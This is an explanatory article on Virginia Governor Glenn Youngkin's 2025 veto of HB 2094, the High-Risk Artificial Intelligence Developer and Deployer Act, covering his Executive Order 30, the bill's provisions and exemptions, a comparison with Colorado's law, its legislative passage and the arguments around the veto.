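# Glenn Youngkin's 2025 veto of Virginia's high-risk AI bill

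## Youngkin and his AI orders for state government

On March 24, 2025, Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor of Virginia, vetoed House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act. The bill would have placed duties on private companies that make or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It would have made Virginia the second US state, after Colorado, with a general law of this kind. Ogletree (2025), an employment law firm, reminded companies that the state's existing discrimination, consumer and privacy laws still covered their use of AI after the veto.

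### How scoring software can discriminate

Employers, lenders and landlords use software to score applicants. The software has often learned from old records, such as whom a company hired and who then did well, and it gives higher scores to new applicants who share features with the people who succeeded. If managers used to turn away most older applicants, the records include that pattern, and the software will tend to repeat it. Deleting age from the data does not fix the problem, because other entries, such as the year of a degree, carry much the same information. Neither the applicant nor the company sees how the software reached its score.

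In VPM News' *Youngkin administration has missed deadline to set AI rules for state police* (2025), Steven Keener, a criminologist at Christopher Newport University, described the same mechanism in police work. He feared that algorithms could "reproduce those historical biases" and that people might question them less than they would a human decision. He acknowledged that supporters of such tools argue they can reduce human bias.

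Lawmakers call the harm algorithmic discrimination, which HB 2094 defined as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment of, or unlawful impact on, people in a protected group. Scoring men and women by different rules is differential treatment. Impact covers a rule that applies to everyone but screens out one group far more often than another. Both must be unlawful to count, and a gap between two groups' scores does not by itself break the law.

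The bill also divided companies by role. A developer builds or substantially modifies a high-risk system and makes it available to others. A deployer uses the system to make decisions about people. If a software company sells a résumé-screening program to a hospital, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A rule for only one of them would miss part of the problem, because the developer knows what data went into the program and the hospital knows who is applying and how it uses the scores.

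### The governor and the legislature

Before entering politics, Youngkin was co-chief executive of the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm in Washington. He served one term as governor, from January 2022 to January 2026, with a pro-business program that emphasized cutting regulation. In 2022 he told agencies to remove a quarter of their regulatory requirements, and by mid-2025 they had removed 26.8%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*.

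In the second half of Youngkin's term, Democrats controlled the General Assembly by 51 seats to 49 in the House of Delegates and 21 to 19 in the Senate. A Virginia governor can sign a bill, veto it, or send it back with proposed amendments. The amended bill becomes law if both chambers accept his amendments; otherwise the original bill returns to him to sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber. With everyone present, that means 67 delegates and 27 senators, so the Democrats would have needed 16 Republicans in the House and six in the Senate.

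Youngkin could have proposed amendments to HB 2094 instead of vetoing it, as he did with many other bills in 2025. His deadline that year was March 24, and the Assembly reconvened on April 2, according to Gentry Locke's *2025 Post Session Legislative Update* (2025). The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) lists 157 vetoes and 160 bills with proposed amendments. The Assembly accepted 69 of his amendments and sent 91 bills back, of which he signed 53 and vetoed 38, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Takes Final Action on 2025 Legislation* (2025).

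### Executive Order 30

When Youngkin vetoed the bill, he had been making AI policy for a year and a half, all of it for the state's own agencies. He started with Executive Directive 5, which his office announced on September 20, 2023. The directive required the Office of Regulatory Management and the state's chief information officer to review AI standards and possible pilot projects in four areas by December 15 (Schulte, 2023, *ORM, VITA to establish use standards, look for testing opportunities*).

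That review led to Executive Order 30, which Youngkin signed on January 18, 2024. Its text, published in the Virginia Code Commission's *The Virginia Register of Regulations* (2024), has five parts: policy standards for agencies, technical standards, guidelines for education, a call for police standards, and a task force. The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA), which oversees the executive branch's computing, was responsible for publishing the standards for agencies.

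Under VITA's *Policy Standards for the Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an agency may use AI only if it expects a benefit for citizens, such as shorter waits, and has concluded after looking at other technology that AI is the best solution. The agency must document its models, and people must check the results for bias. No agency may use "unexplainable" AI in any decision or approval. Read strictly, this would rule out a great deal of AI, because even specialists struggle to trace how a large neural network arrives at an answer. The standards include no test for whether a system is explainable.

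Approval runs in steps:

1. The agency enters the system in a registry that VITA keeps, and states whether the AI will make recommendations or decisions.
2. The agency's IT representative and its information security officer review the system and approve it.
3. VITA and the state's chief information officer review the planned use.
4. The cabinet secretary responsible for the agency approves or rejects it.

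The Secretary of Administration also reviews the ethical issues, in consultation with the governor's chief counsel. According to *Executive Order 30 and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, slides for an agency briefing (Heslinga, Smith and Cherkis, 2024), a registry entry includes the system's purpose, sensitivity, inputs, outputs, algorithm and data sets. The slides also give the technical standard's definition of AI, which excludes ordinary software automation and workflows. An agency that automates decisions with fixed rules may therefore fall outside the process.

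Officials who approve a system must verify that it will not cause unlawful discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. They must consider many characteristics, including age, race, disability, veteran status and lawful source of income. Youngkin's administration was asking its own agencies to look for the same harm that HB 2094 addressed in private business.

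The standards also require agencies to disclose their use of AI in decisions. When an AI system produces a decision, the agency must attach a notice that the decision "was generated by artificial intelligence", or a milder notice if AI only assisted. If the decision concerns a citizen, the agency must also disclose how AI contributed to it, how far a person checked it, and what appeals are available. Agencies must provide the appeal information only "if appealing is an option", so the standards create no new right to appeal.

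The standards have outlasted Youngkin's term. VITA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026), a June 2026 revision, keeps the discrimination check and the ban on unexplainable systems, and adds a requirement that agencies tell people before using AI to make decisions about them. It also exempts AI embedded in standard commercial software from the approval process, an exemption that covers more AI as vendors build it into ordinary office products.

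The order was looser for schools and colleges. *Virginia's AI Guidelines for Educators* (2025), a page from the state's community college system (VCCS), summarizes the guidelines, under which educators are to protect students' data, guard against biased results and never let AI fully replace teachers. Schools and school systems set their own acceptable-use rules and honor codes.

Youngkin proposed $600,000 in his budget for pilot projects to test the new standards, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Signs Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The budget still needed the legislature's approval.

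### Whom the order bound

Executive Order 30 applies to agencies, boards, public universities and other bodies in the state's executive branch. It does not cover courts, the legislature, local governments or private businesses. A person whose claim for state benefits passes through an AI system should get a notice about it, but the order does nothing for someone whom a private bank turns down using similar software. The order sets no fines and creates no right to sue, and any later governor can amend or rescind it.

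Some of the rules in Youngkin's orders apply by contract to companies that sell to the state. Ogletree pointed out that vendors must meet VITA's requirements on transparency, risk and data protection before agencies can use their products. The rules don't cover what those companies do with their own job applicants or customers.

Advocates of light regulation liked the order for this reason. *Breaking Down Virginia Gov. Youngkin's New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from ALEC, a conservative association of state legislators, praised it for concentrating on government use and protecting private innovation. In *Virginia's New AI Executive Order Is A Model For Other States*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Castro thought that clear rules would help agencies adopt AI faster, though he found some of the education guidelines fearful in tone.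 Neither assessed whether the order protected people who deal with private companies, and it would be unfair to fault the order for not doing so, since Youngkin had not given it that purpose. That question became relevant only when he cited the order in his veto of HB 2094.

### The police standards and the task force

The order gave the Secretary of Public Safety and the attorney general's office nine months, until October 18, 2024, to write AI standards for state law enforcement. In June 2025 VPM News found that there were still no standards, and a spokesman for Youngkin replied that the administration was working to finalize them. The Virginia Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security's *Model Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Law Enforcement* appeared by January 2026. Under its six short points, a human must review every AI result, state police agencies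 must comply with Executive Order 30, and local departments "should consider" something similar. The guidelines don't mention facial recognition and have no specific rule for predictive analytics, although they list crime prediction among the uses that the Virginia State Police was evaluating.

The task force was also slow to start. Youngkin named ten members on October 16, 2024, nine months after the order, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces a New Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Overview of the AI Task Force* includes advice on AI legislation and on the state's own systems among the group's duties. By the end it had twelve members, including professors, education specialists, business people and fellows of several policy institutes. None is listed as representing a civil rights,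 consumer or labor organization.

The Virginia AI Task Force's final report, *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026), came out on January 14, days before Youngkin left office and almost ten months after the veto. The task force counted more than 120 uses of AI that state bodies were studying or applying, such as translating websites and processing permits and claims faster. On private business, it argued that existing civil rights, privacy and consumer laws already deal with most misuses, and that legislators should identify a gap before they write a new law. But it wanted citizens to know whether and how AI had figured in a decision about them.

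In the report, the members overstated Executive Order 30 when they wrote that it ensures that a human reviews every AI output and makes the final decision. VITA's 2024 standards require people to validate results for bias, but they also provide for systems that make decisions on their own. The registry must record whether a system does this, and the notice for a decision "generated by" AI is meant for such cases.

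### Youngkin's orders of 2025

Youngkin also issued two narrower orders. In February 2025 he banned AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on state government devices and networks, a State Police spokesman told VPM News. On July 11, 2025, less than four months after the veto, he issued Executive Order 51, which used AI in his deregulation program. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025) described a pilot with "agentic" AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The pilot is meant to help agencies review regulations and guidance documents and find text to streamline.

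### The other AI bills of 2025

Youngkin returned another AI bill, HB 1642, with amendments instead of vetoing it. The bill concerned AI tools that produce recommendations or predictions in criminal cases, for instance about bail, sentencing or parole. The version that the Assembly first passed barred decisions based solely on such a recommendation. Youngkin's amendments concerned human oversight, according to *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), from the court reporters' association's JCR. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025) shows that the act was approved on April 2, the day the Assembly reconvened.

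The Division of Legislative Services says that Youngkin's amendments removed a provision that left the use of these tools open to legal challenge. But the section in the Code of Virginia (2025) contains that provision, next to the new requirement that no such decision be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The error is more likely in the Division's summary, because the approval date suggests that the Assembly accepted the amendments unchanged, and the bill is not among those Youngkin acted on in May. Either way, defendants in Virginia can contest an AI tool's output.

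HB 2124 dealt with synthetic content, meaning images, sound or video generated or altered by computer. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, Virginia became the first state to address nonconsensual sexual deepfakes when it amended its "revenge porn" law in 2019. HB 2124 is not on the lists of signed or vetoed bills that Youngkin's office published in May 2025. Those lists cover only bills that the Assembly had returned to him in April, so they do not show whether HB 2124 became law.

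HB 2046 came closest to Executive Order 30 in subject. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2046* (2025) would have set statutory rules for public bodies' high-risk AI, requiring an assessment before each system went into use and a public registry. It used much of HB 2094's vocabulary, but its "developers" and "deployers" were only public bodies. The bill seems not to have become law. Its absence from the same May lists is equally weak evidence, but there is better evidence in VITA's 2026 policy, which does not include the chapter HB 2046 would have created among the statutes that give it authority.

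## What HB 2094 would have required, and how it passed

HB 2094 would have applied only to software that came close to making a decision by itself. The definition that sets this limit in the final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), has two possible meanings, so it is hard to tell how close the software would have had to come.

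### Which systems the bill covered

The bill applied only to machine learning, meaning software that builds statistical models from data. It would not have covered a program that rejected every applicant whose income fell below a fixed threshold.

A high-risk system was one meant for consequential decisions. These were decisions with a material legal, or similarly significant, effect on whether a Virginia resident gets one of nine things:

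1. parole, probation, a pardon or other release from prison or court supervision
2. enrollment or an opportunity in education
3. access to employment
4. a financial or lending service
5. access to health care
6. housing
7. insurance
8. marital status
9. a legal service

A landlord who used a score only to demand a larger deposit would not have made a consequential decision, because the bill's list covered whether people get things such as housing, not what they pay for them. Some entries on the list would also have had little effect, because the bill's duties fell on "persons", which it defined to exclude governments. That left out parole boards, courts, and public schools and universities.

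The system also had to be "specifically intended" to make such a decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in it. The bill did not specify whose intention counted. A landlord who asked a general-purpose program to rank rental applications would intend it for a housing decision, but the program's maker would not.

A factor was substantial only if an AI system generated it, it could alter the outcome, and it was the principal basis for the decision. The bill defined "principal basis" as using an output to make a decision without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human".

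The "or" between those two phrases is ambiguous. If it works as it does in "without a coat or a hat," the definition requires the absence of both human involvement and meaningful consideration, and the bill does not cover a system if an employee merely glances at its score. But if the absence of either is enough, the bill still applies when the employee looks at the score without giving it real thought.

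Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*, a law firm's summary, read the bill as covering only systems that operate without human oversight. The rest of the text gives somewhat better support to a wider reading that includes systems with human involvement, though no court ever had to choose between the two. The bill already named systems that decide autonomously, so "substantial factor" would add almost nothing if it also required that no human take part. The final section also directed courts to construe consumers' protections broadly.

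### A tenant-screening score

Suppose a company with several apartment buildings buys a program that scores rental applicants from 0 to 100, using their applications, credit records and past evictions. If the program rejects everyone below 60 and sends the email itself, the bill clearly applies, because housing is on the list and the program makes the decision autonomously, as its maker intended. The maker is the developer and the apartment company is the deployer.

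Now suppose the program sends each score to a leasing agent, who decides. If the agent reads the application, calls the previous landlord and sometimes accepts a person with a score of 45, the agent has given the matter meaningful consideration, and the bill does not apply. But the agent might instead click "reject" within seconds whenever the score is below 60. Applicants would then get the same results as under the automatic program, yet the bill would not cover the company if any human involvement were enough to exempt it.

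The bill excluded systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or perform a "preparatory task" before an assessment. A software maker could also argue that its score was preparation for the agent's own assessment.

### Whether job applicants counted

The bill would have protected "consumers", defined as Virginia residents acting only in an individual or household context. It expressly excluded people acting in a "commercial or employment context". Its list of consequential decisions included those about access to employment, but a decision counted only if it affected a consumer. If job applicants are acting in an employment context, the employment entry would have covered no one.

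Legislators probably did not intend to exclude all employment decisions. The bill exempted AI that the federal government acquires, except for high-risk systems used in employment or housing decisions, and that exception makes little sense if employment decisions were never covered. The most likely explanation is that an applicant is still a private individual, while an existing employee is in an employment context. The bill would then have covered hiring but not promotion, pay or dismissal. Ogletree Deakins' *Charting the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) likewise advised that the bill would regulate decisions about access to employment.

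### What developers had to do

HB 2094 would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in a system's intended and contracted uses. Most of their work would have been documentation. Before supplying a high-risk system, a developer would have had to give the customer a statement of its intended uses and documents describing its limits, its discrimination risks, how it had been tested and how to monitor it. The documents would have needed enough information for the customer to write an impact assessment, and the developer would have had 90 days to update them after a substantial modification. The developer could have withheld trade secrets if it gave notice and a reason.

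The bill would also have required developers of high-risk generative systems to make their output identifiable as synthetic, using industry-standard tools or their own. This rule exempted text-only content. Few programs both produce images, sound or video and make decisions about jobs or housing, so the rule would probably have applied to very little.

### What deployers had to do

Before using the automatic screening program, the apartment company would have needed a risk management program, with staff and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. It would also have needed an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, the steps taken to reduce that risk, and whether the scores were valid and reliable. The company would have had to do another assessment before using a significantly updated version, and to keep the records,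 including the raw data from its performance tests, for at least three years after it stopped using the program.

The company would also have had to give applicants a notice when it used the program "to interact with a consumer". The notice would have had to describe the program in plain language, including which personal characteristics it measured and how they were relevant to the decision. Calculating a score in the background arguably isn't interacting with an applicant, so some applicants might have learned of the program only after they were rejected.

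A rejected applicant could then get three things:

- the main reasons, including how far the AI contributed and where its data came from
- a chance to correct inaccurate personal data
- an appeal, with human review where "technically reasonable and practicable"

The company would have had to provide these three things only if its decision drew on personal data that the applicant had not supplied directly. The screening program used credit and eviction records, so its applicants would have been entitled to them. An employer whose software scored only the applicant's résumé would not have had to provide any of them.

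### Protection for companies that followed a framework

If the attorney general sued a company that had met these requirements, the court would presume the company had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise.

To help companies reach that position, the bill also presumed that a system met the "related requirements" if it conformed to the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Other recognized frameworks would also have qualified. A company could therefore have built its risk program on the NIST framework and relied on that in court. It would presumably still have had duties that the framework does not address, such as giving reasons to a rejected tenant.

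### Exclusions and exemptions

The bill listed 19 technologies that could not be classified as high-risk. Most were everyday tools such as calculators, spreadsheets, databases, spell checkers, firewalls and web hosting. The more important exemptions were for autonomous vehicles, anti-fraud software without facial recognition, and chatbots that give information or recommendations under a policy against discriminatory or unlawful content.

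Three regulated industries had exemptions of their own:

- **Banks and other lenders.** Banks, credit unions, mortgage lenders and their service providers satisfied the bill automatically if a state or federal regulator oversaw them under any published guidance on high-risk AI. The guidance did not have to be as strict as the bill.
- **Insurers.** The bill did not apply to insurers that the State Corporation Commission supervises and can examine under Virginia's insurance laws on unfair discrimination.
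- **Health care.** Telehealth services were exempt. So were health care organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when they used AI for administrative work or for recommendations that a health care provider had to act on.

A more general clause protected a company's ability to "provide a product or service specifically requested by a consumer". A lender could have argued that everyone who applies for a loan has requested a service. But the company would have had to prove that an exemption applied, and courts would have had to read exemptions narrowly. The bill excluded governments and much of finance, insurance and medicine, so it would have mattered most to private employers, landlords, private colleges and lenders without an exemption.

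### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. A violation carried a civil penalty of up to $1,000, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if it was willful, plus the state's legal costs. Each violation counted separately. If a court treated each applicant as one violation, a landlord who failed to give reasons to 200 rejected applicants could have owed $200,000, even if none of the violations were willful.

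Before suing, the attorney general would have had to consult the company and determine whether it could fix the problem. If it could, the attorney general could have chosen to give it 45 days to do so. A company that found a violation itself would have had a defense if it fixed the violation within 45 days, reported the fix to the attorney general with evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with the bill.

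Individuals could not have sued under the bill, but they could still have sued under other laws, as a rejected tenant might under a fair housing law. The bill would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

### How it differed from Colorado's law

Much of HB 2094's wording came from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Colorado's governor signed that bill on May 17, 2024, according to Plural Policy's *SB 24-205* (2024). The two bills define algorithmic discrimination almost identically, and 18 of the 19 technologies that Virginia's bill excluded are also on Colorado's list. The table compares HB 2094 with Colorado's law as enacted in 2024.

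| Point | Virginia's HB 2094 | Colorado's SB 24-205 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the decision | Makes it, or is its principal basis | Makes it, or assists in it and could alter the outcome |
| Test for a high-risk system | What it is intended to do | What it does when deployed |
| Cost and terms of a service | Not covered | Covered |
| Essential government services | Not listed | Listed |
| Excluded technologies | Excluded whatever their use | Excluded unless they make, or are a substantial factor in, a consequential decision |
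| Impact assessment | Before first use and before significant updates | At least yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Reasons, correction and appeal | Only if the decision used data from other sources | After any adverse decision |
| Bank exemption | Any applicable AI guidance is enough | Guidance must be at least equivalent to the law |
| Discrimination reports to the attorney general | None | Within 90 days |
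| Relief for small deployers | None | Partial, below 50 employees |
| Rules by the attorney general | No power to issue them | Power to issue them |
| Penalty | Up to $1,000, or $1,000 to $10,000 if willful | No figure; a violation is a deceptive trade practice |
| Chance to fix a violation | 45 days, at the attorney general's discretion | No set period, but a defense for companies that find and fix their own violations |
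| Private lawsuits | No | No |
| Start | July 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

The largest difference is in AI's role in the decision. Colorado's law would have applied to the tenant-screening score even if a careful leasing agent made the final choice, as long as the score contributed to that choice and could change the result.

Colorado also required companies to report algorithmic discrimination caused by their own systems. A deployer had 90 days after discovering it to notify the attorney general. A developer had 90 days to notify the attorney general and its known customers after its own testing or a credible report from a deployer revealed such a problem. Under HB 2094, the attorney general could have demanded a company's impact assessment during an investigation, but the company would have had no duty to report discrimination on its own initiative.

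Colorado's law let deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public website statement. To qualify, they also had to avoid training the system on their own data, keep to the developer's intended uses, and give consumers access to any suitable impact assessment from the developer. They still had to use reasonable care, notify people, give reasons and offer appeals. HB 2094 would have put the same duties on a landlord with five employees as on a national chain, which made it easier to criticize over compliance costs.

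### Maldonado and the groups behind the bill

Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat, sponsored HB 2094. She had introduced her first attempt, HB 747, in January 2024. It also set standards for developers and deployers, but on February 5 a House committee postponed it to 2025, according to LegiScan's *VA HB747* (2024).

Maldonado also sat on Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a group of twelve legislators. The commission's AI report, Palissery's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists her as one of the four members of its AI subcommittee. The subcommittee discussed HB 747 on September 3, 2024. Another bill, SB 487, directed the commission to study AI in public bodies (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2024), but HB 2094 dealt with private companies, so it was not simply the product of that study.

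Maldonado also served on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, with Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of Colorado's law. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, planned the group in 2023, and it began that September with more than 60 lawmakers, according to Pluribus News. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with mostly private funding, convened and facilitated the group. By October 2024 it had over 200 members of both parties from more than 45 states, the think tank announced (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

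Members of the group, including Maldonado and Rodriguez, said in an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, that they planned to release draft model bills by the beginning of January 2025. Maldonado filed HB 2094 on January 7. The timing suggests a connection, but the letter does not mention her bill, and she could have taken the shared wording directly from Colorado's law.

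The Future of Privacy Forum withdrew from the group on February 25, five days after HB 2094 passed. Critics of state AI laws had accused the forum of importing European-style regulation. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied this and said that lawmakers had set the group's agenda.

### From the first draft to the final vote

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), as Maldonado introduced it, listed eight kinds of decision and covered the "cost or terms" of services. It allowed a deployer's size and costs to be considered in judging the deployer's risk program. It put duties on integrators, who build AI into their own software, and on distributors, who would have had to pull noncompliant systems from the market.

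A House committee rewrote the bill on January 27. The Virginia General Assembly's text of that date dropped distributors, the words "cost or terms" and the allowance for size and costs. It added marital status and changed "employment" to "access to employment". The rewrite also made the bill stricter in some ways, giving developers a general duty of care and letting deployers claim the presumption of reasonable care only after an independent audit for bias.

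The House rejected this version on February 3 in favor of one from its Appropriations Committee. The draft that a Senate committee considered on February 12 no longer included the audit requirement or the duties for integrators. The January 27 version had granted reasons and appeals after any adverse decision, but the final text granted them only when the decision used outside data.

At the February 12 meeting, Maldonado told senators that she had worked on the bill with stakeholders for more than a year and that each had won some points and lost others, as Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia supported the amended bill. On February 11, Consumer Reports had urged the committee in *House Bill 2094* (2025) to reject the bill unless senators closed its loopholes.

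The votes were close, according to VPAP's *HB2094* (2025), a bill history from the Virginia Public Access Project:

| Date in 2025 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House technology committee | 12 | 10 |
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | 12 | 10 |
| February 4 | Full House | 51 | 47 |
| February 12 | Senate General Laws and Technology Committee | 9 | 3 (3 abstained) |
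| February 14 | Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee | 9 | 4 |
| February 19 | Full Senate, amended text | 21 | 19 |
| February 20 | Full House, accepting the Senate's text | 52 | 46 |

The Senate's tally matched its party division. In the final House vote, the bill received one more vote than there were Democrats, so at least one Republican supported it. Neither chamber came near the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Assembly sent the bill to Youngkin on March 11. He had not taken a public position on it, and Maldonado had told colleagues she was open to further changes.

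## The veto statement, its arguments and the reactions

Business groups asked Youngkin to veto HB 2094 before the House gave it final approval. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business lobby, wrote to him on February 19, the day before that vote. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, told him on February 20 that the bill ran counter to the Trump administration's new AI policy. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, also asked for a veto and likened the bill to European Union regulation.

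In the week before the deadline, Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, warned in Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, that the bill might turn the state "from an AI hub into a ghost town". Renee Ding, who manages a fund supporting Democratic candidates, responded to the industry in Cardinal News (2025), calling the bill thoughtful and narrow. A spokesperson for Youngkin said on March 19 that he was still reviewing many of the 900 bills on his desk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025).

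Consumer advocates also opposed the bill, but because they thought it was too weak. Consumer Reports expected its loopholes to lead to widespread noncompliance. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to all senators on February 16, after a committee had rewritten the bill. They asked senators to vote no unless the Senate made large changes, such as covering workers and letting people sue.

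The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for* HB 2094 include objections from payments, software and technology groups. The only supporter among the commenters is the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and none of them are labor or civil rights groups. Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research objected that the bill did not count widening an applicant pool to increase diversity as discrimination. He considered such efforts discriminatory and illegal.

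### Executive Order 30 as an alternative

*Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025) is about 300 words long. In it, Youngkin argued that his executive order already provided responsible governance of AI, that existing laws protected consumers, and that the bill was too rigid for a fast-moving industry. He also argued that the bill would burden small firms most and reduce jobs and investment in Virginia. The Chamber and R Street also made the points about existing law, small firms and growth in their letters. Youngkin did not explain why he vetoed the bill instead of proposing amendments.

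Youngkin accurately described Executive Order 30 as governing AI "across the Executive Branch". But HB 2094 excluded governments, so the order and the bill had very little in common. Though the order is good evidence that he did not object to all AI rules, it is not a reason to reject rules for private companies.

Maldonado also doubted that executive action would last. The Washington Examiner quoted her as wanting rules that "don't expire depending on who's in office". So far, though, the standards for agencies have outlasted Youngkin's term.

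### Existing laws

Youngkin wrote that many laws already deal with discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. Thierer (2025) had made the discrimination argument in more detail in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*. He told a House subcommittee that the Virginia Code already prohibits discrimination in employment, housing and public accommodations, so any algorithmic discrimination was illegal before the bill. He was right about the prohibition, since the bill covered only discrimination that was already unlawful.

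The bill would have required more work before a decision and more disclosure after it. Without it, Virginia law does not explicitly require impact assessments, new disclosures or formal risk management programs, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025). These duties matter because a discrimination case usually starts with someone noticing a problem. Consumer Reports described a résumé-screening program that identified having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the two best predictors of job performance. A woman rejected by such a program might have a good claim under existing law but never find out.

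HB 2094 would have only partly helped her. If the bill covered job applicants, the employer would have had to check the program for foreseeable discrimination, but would not have had to give her reasons for a score based only on her résumé.

Federal law already requires companies to disclose some of this information. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a tenant-screening report must tell the applicant so and name the company that supplied the report, and the applicant can dispute errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. HB 2094 would also have required an explanation of the AI's part in the decision and a chance to appeal.

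The Chamber wanted legislators to add rules only where existing laws fell short. It complained that the General Assembly had never analyzed whether Virginia law already covered the harms the bill targeted. This criticism was fair, but it also applies to the veto, since Youngkin cited no such analysis when he concluded that existing laws were enough.

HB 2094 had little to do with libel. The Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) reports that on the day of the veto, Youngkin signed another of Maldonado's bills, HB 2124, which extends defamation law to AI-generated content and makes it a crime to use such content for fraud. By signing it, he agreed that existing law needed an addition, at least on defamation.

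Consumer Reports feared that HB 2094 might weaken existing law. Civil rights statutes ban discrimination, whereas the bill asked only for reasonable care and presumed that a company had taken such care if it met the bill's requirements. A company could then comply with the AI law and violate employment law with the same hiring tool, which might confuse a jury. The presumption applied only to cases under the bill, so the danger was indirect. Judges might have started to read the older laws in the same lenient way.

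### A rigid framework in a fast-moving field

Youngkin did not say which parts of the bill he found rigid. Its approach to managing risk was fairly flexible. It relied on the latest NIST and ISO standards, so the expected methods would have changed whenever those bodies revised their standards, without a new vote by the legislature. Ogletree Deakins pointed out that a deployer could have used one impact assessment for several comparable systems. In the Transparency Coalition's *Victory in Virginia*, co-founder Jai Jaisimha praised a clause that let companies reuse assessments written for an equivalent law elsewhere.

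The nine kinds of decision, the 19 excluded technologies and the principal-basis test were harder to change, because they were written into the bill and the attorney general had no power to adjust them by rule. The bill also required new paperwork for significantly changed versions of a system. AI companies often release new versions within months, so this could have become a regular expense.

Thierer complained that terms such as "consequential decisions" and "substantial factors" were so vague that companies would have to wait for officials to interpret them, in what he called a "highly politicized permitting process". The final text had no permit system, and companies would have written their own assessments. His criticism of the wording was stronger, because the principal-basis test was ambiguous and, without rules from the attorney general, companies might have had to wait for a court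 to settle its meaning.

Consumer Reports also wanted flexibility, but as a way to make companies' duties stricter over time. It proposed dropping the presumption of reasonable care so that the law could require more as bias testing became easier and cheaper.

### Small firms

Youngkin's best argument was that the bill would be hardest on "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments". The Chamber had pointed out that HB 2094, unlike Virginia's consumer privacy law, had no explicit relief for small businesses. Compliance costs do not shrink much with company size, because a landlord with 20 apartments needs someone to read the law, write the policy and keep the records, just as a landlord with 20,000 does.

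The bill would have covered far fewer small businesses than the Chamber suggested in its letter. The Chamber cited its own report that 98% of small businesses use tools that are in some way AI-enabled. Most such tools are not used to decide who gets a job or an apartment, and the bill expressly excluded many of them. The principal-basis test would have narrowed the bill's coverage further.

A startup that sold tenant-screening software would have been in a harder position, because it would have had the same documentation duties as a large competitor. Even a firm that the bill did not cover might have paid a lawyer to confirm this.

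The exemptions for banks, insurers and much of health care left more of the burden of compliance on smaller and less regulated businesses. *State Legislation on AI*, a defense of the veto from the free-market Pelican Institute, includes an example from the Center for Data Innovation. An insurer that used AI to decide on home loans would probably have been exempt, while a housing association that used AI to screen tenants would have had to comply.

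Youngkin could have addressed the burden on small firms by proposing an amendment that gave small deployers partial relief, as Colorado's law does. This would have weakened the bill's protection against discrimination, since a small landlord's software can discriminate as easily as a large one's, but it would have resolved the objection without ending the bill.

### Jobs and investment

Youngkin wrote that his administration had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 startups and had added thousands of technology jobs, and that HB 2094 would undermine this progress. He did not estimate how many jobs or how much investment the state would lose under the bill.

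Other opponents gave large figures for what Virginia stood to lose. Kovacevich said 330,000 people depended on the state's technology sector. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy's *Virginia Bill Could Cripple AI Innovation, Putting U.S. Behind China, Warns VIPP* (2025), a press release from January 29, cited 74,000 jobs from data centers. Both figures cover whole industries, and neither Kovacevich nor the institute calculated what share the bill would endanger. HB 2094 would have regulated decisions about people in Virginia, not the construction or operation of data centers, and it excluded web hosting.

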